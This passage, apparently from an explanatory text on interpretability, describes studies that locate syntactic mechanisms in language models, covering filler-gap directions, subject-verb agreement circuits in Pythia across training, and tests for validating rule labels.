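A training procedure adjusts $w$ to make the swap produce the source sentence's ending as reliably as possible. For example, if the base is "I know that the man liked" and the source is "I know who the man liked", the swap should change the prediction from "him" to a full stop.

Success on sentences like these is weak evidence for a rule, because the procedure chose $w$ to succeed on them. The direction might encode the difference between "who" and "that", or might simply make a full stop more likely. Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested each direction on other constructions:

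| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

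A direction for the word "who" should fail on clefts, because they contain no "who" in either version. To check for directions that only make a full stop more likely, the study included a control with the same endings but no filler, where "ran" can end the sentence but "liked" needs "him" after it. The other control was subject-verb agreement.

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on all but one of seven constructions and tested them on the one left out. In single-clause sentences, these directions worked significantly better on the new construction than on either control, at every word position. But it also mattered whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). The coefficients of the study's regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model give these average effects, where 2 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the source's ending by about seven:

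| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar construction, same type of filler | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same type of filler | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Familiar construction, other type of filler | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, other type of filler | 0.5 | 6.8 |

A direction at the verb works almost as well on a new construction as on familiar ones, which fits the label "filler present". At the filler, the type of filler matters more than the construction, so the direction there seems to partly represent "who" and "what". At the verb, the effect of having a person or a thing as the filler is harder to interpret, because the sentences about things also used different verbs and endings ("built" and "it" instead of "liked" and "him").

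Directions transferred unevenly between constructions. Those from embedded questions, which are common in English, worked well on several other constructions, and directions from other constructions worked well on pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was"), which are rare. Directions from relative clauses, the most common of the constructions, transferred less widely. Directions trained on single clauses also worked less well in longer sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Their effect dropped at "said" and did not recover until "liked", whereas a general rule would keep the filler active across the clause boundary.

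Boguraev and colleagues leave open how systematic a behaviour must be to count as following a rule, and note that people's use of grammar also varies. Their results seem to support a shared mechanism that is less general than the textbook rule.

Finding a shared direction also doesn't show whether the same heads and neurons produce it in each construction. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) swapped the activations of individual heads and MLP blocks between minimal pairs, without training anything. In Pythia-1B, the same few heads in the middle layers carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. For words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question, the important components differed between constructions, so "licenses 'any'" would be a poor label for any one component.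 On sentences with entirely new vocabulary, the results of DAS varied considerably, while those of the direct swaps were stable. A learned direction therefore needs testing on new words as well as new constructions.

### Necessity and sufficiency of an agreement circuit

Yao and colleagues followed one circuit, for subject-verb agreement, through the whole training of a model. They studied Pythia-1b and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, with sentence pairs like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They measured the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the probability of the singular verb divided by that of the plural verb (or the reverse, when the base sentence is plural). Two scores describe how much of this gap a set of components $C$ controls:

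$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{C \leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

$G_b$ is the gap on the base sentence, and $G_s$ is the gap on the source sentence, whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. $G_{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}$ is the gap on the base sentence when the components' activations are set to their averages, and $G_{C \leftarrow s}$ is the gap on the base sentence when they are set to their values from the source sentence.

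For the final circuit in Pythia-1b, $G_b$ is 3.48 and $G_s$ is −3.48. Mean ablation of the circuit reduces the gap to 0.76, so its necessity is

$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 0.78$$

The odds in favour of the right verb fall from about 32 to 1 to about 2 to 1. With the source activations, the gap becomes −2.29, so the model now prefers the wrong verb, and the sufficiency is

$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} = 0.83$$

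"Sufficient" here refers to the effect of the swap, which is an interchange intervention in an otherwise intact model. The score doesn't show that the circuit could produce agreement without the rest of the network, so it isn't comparable with the circuit faithfulness of 0.20 in the garden-path study.

### The circuit changes after the model has learned agreement

Early in training, Pythia-1b always chose singular verbs. By step 2,000 of 143,000, it chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. Judging by its answers, the model learned agreement early and changed very little afterward.

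The components behind those answers changed a great deal. The table shows the lower of the two scores for the three main heads, and roughly how many neurons at the subject were needed to reach 50% on both scores:

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 | Neurons at the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% | 555 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
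| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

A researcher who examined the model at step 2,000 could have labelled head 7 in layer 15 "carries the subject's number to the verb" and supported the label with a good intervention. By the end of training the label would be almost entirely wrong, although the model still got nearly all the sentences right. Repeating the behavioural test would not have revealed the change, so researchers need to record which version of the model a label describes and run new interventions after further training.

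Labels for the neurons would have lasted better. Of the 31 subject neurons at the end of training, 29 were already among the 41 at step 50,000. To see where their information went, Yao and colleagues swapped a neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from that position fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Many of the same neurons acted first through the layer 15 head and later through the layer 13 head.

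The pattern was similar but less regular in the ten Pythia-410m runs, and the leading head changed in six of them. Most runs needed far fewer neurons at the end than at step 2,000, though in some the number rose again late in training, most sharply in a run whose performance had suddenly dropped. Yao and colleagues don't know why circuits shrink or change heads, but they suggest that the early, scattered circuit may serve as a scaffold for a more specialised one. This also makes it more plausible that GPT-2's subject heads are leftovers, but nobody can check that directly because GPT-2's intermediate versions are not public.

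### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to these parts:

| Part | Position | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons in layers 1 to 12 | Subject | Active on plural nouns, near zero on singular nouns and other words |
| Head 7 in layer 13 | Word before the verb | Carries the number there from the subject |
| 3 neurons in layer 14 | Word before the verb | Favour the correct verb form |
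| 5 neurons in layers 14 and 15 | Word before the verb | Favour the wrong verb form |

They chose candidates mainly with a variant of attribution patching, added a few by hand, and removed those that made little difference. The five neurons that favour the wrong form are surprising, but they belong to the mechanism, since ablating them together increased the agreement gap by about 25%. Within the head, one direction in its 256-dimensional space accounted for essentially the whole effect.

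The circuit also worked on sentences that had played no part in its discovery:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency was 82% with new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verb pairs. It was also 85% in sentences like "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where another noun comes before the subject. This last result is good evidence against the rival label "number of the first noun", which the original sentences could not rule out.

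When an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and on average the swap no longer reversed the model's preference. Yao and colleagues suspect that the last eight neurons work only directly after a noun. If so, the label for these neurons should include that restriction, and other neurons must take over after an adverb.

Yao and colleagues do not claim to have found the complete mechanism. They left out the first layer's MLP because ablating it damaged the model's predictions generally. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information. A larger gap is that the units that find the subject still have no labels. The ten subject neurons respond to plural nouns, so they would presumably also fire on "doctors" in "The guard near the doctors", and something has to make the head take its information from "guard"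 instead. The circuit shows how number information moves through the model after it has found the subject.

### Tests for a rule label

For the label "keep the subject's number until its verb", each of these tests can exclude a different rival explanation:

| Test | Example | Rival explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | The key to the cabinet / The keys to the cabinet | The unit responds to the topic or to other words |
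| Distractor after the subject | The key to the cabinets | It tracks the latest noun |
| Distractor before the subject | At the office, the keys to the cabinet | It tracks the first noun |
| New construction | The keys that the guard found | It depends on one sentence template |
| Intervention on the stored number | Give "The keys to the cabinet" the number from "The key to the cabinet" | The network encodes the number without using it |

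Testing other rule labels requires different near misses. Feature 4/14907, labelled "ends of subordinate clauses", might instead fire wherever a comma is likely. Two kinds of sentence would help distinguish these explanations. In a list such as "She bought apples, pears", a comma can follow "apples" although no subordinate clause ends there. In "He left after the politician signed the bill", the subordinate clause ends with a full stop instead of a comma.

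If a direction carries only the subject's number, swapping it should change "are" to "is" without changing the tense or the topic. In a sentence with two subjects, the swap should affect only the verb that agrees with that subject. The LSTM's number units failed this test because the outer subject's number also influenced the inner verb. The relative clauses that Yao and colleagues used can't reveal this error, because they are in the past tense and "liked" is the same for singular and plural. A suitable test would use "The guards that the doctor near the pilots likes are". Swapping in the number from "The guard" should change the prediction "are" to "is" and leave "likes" as it was.
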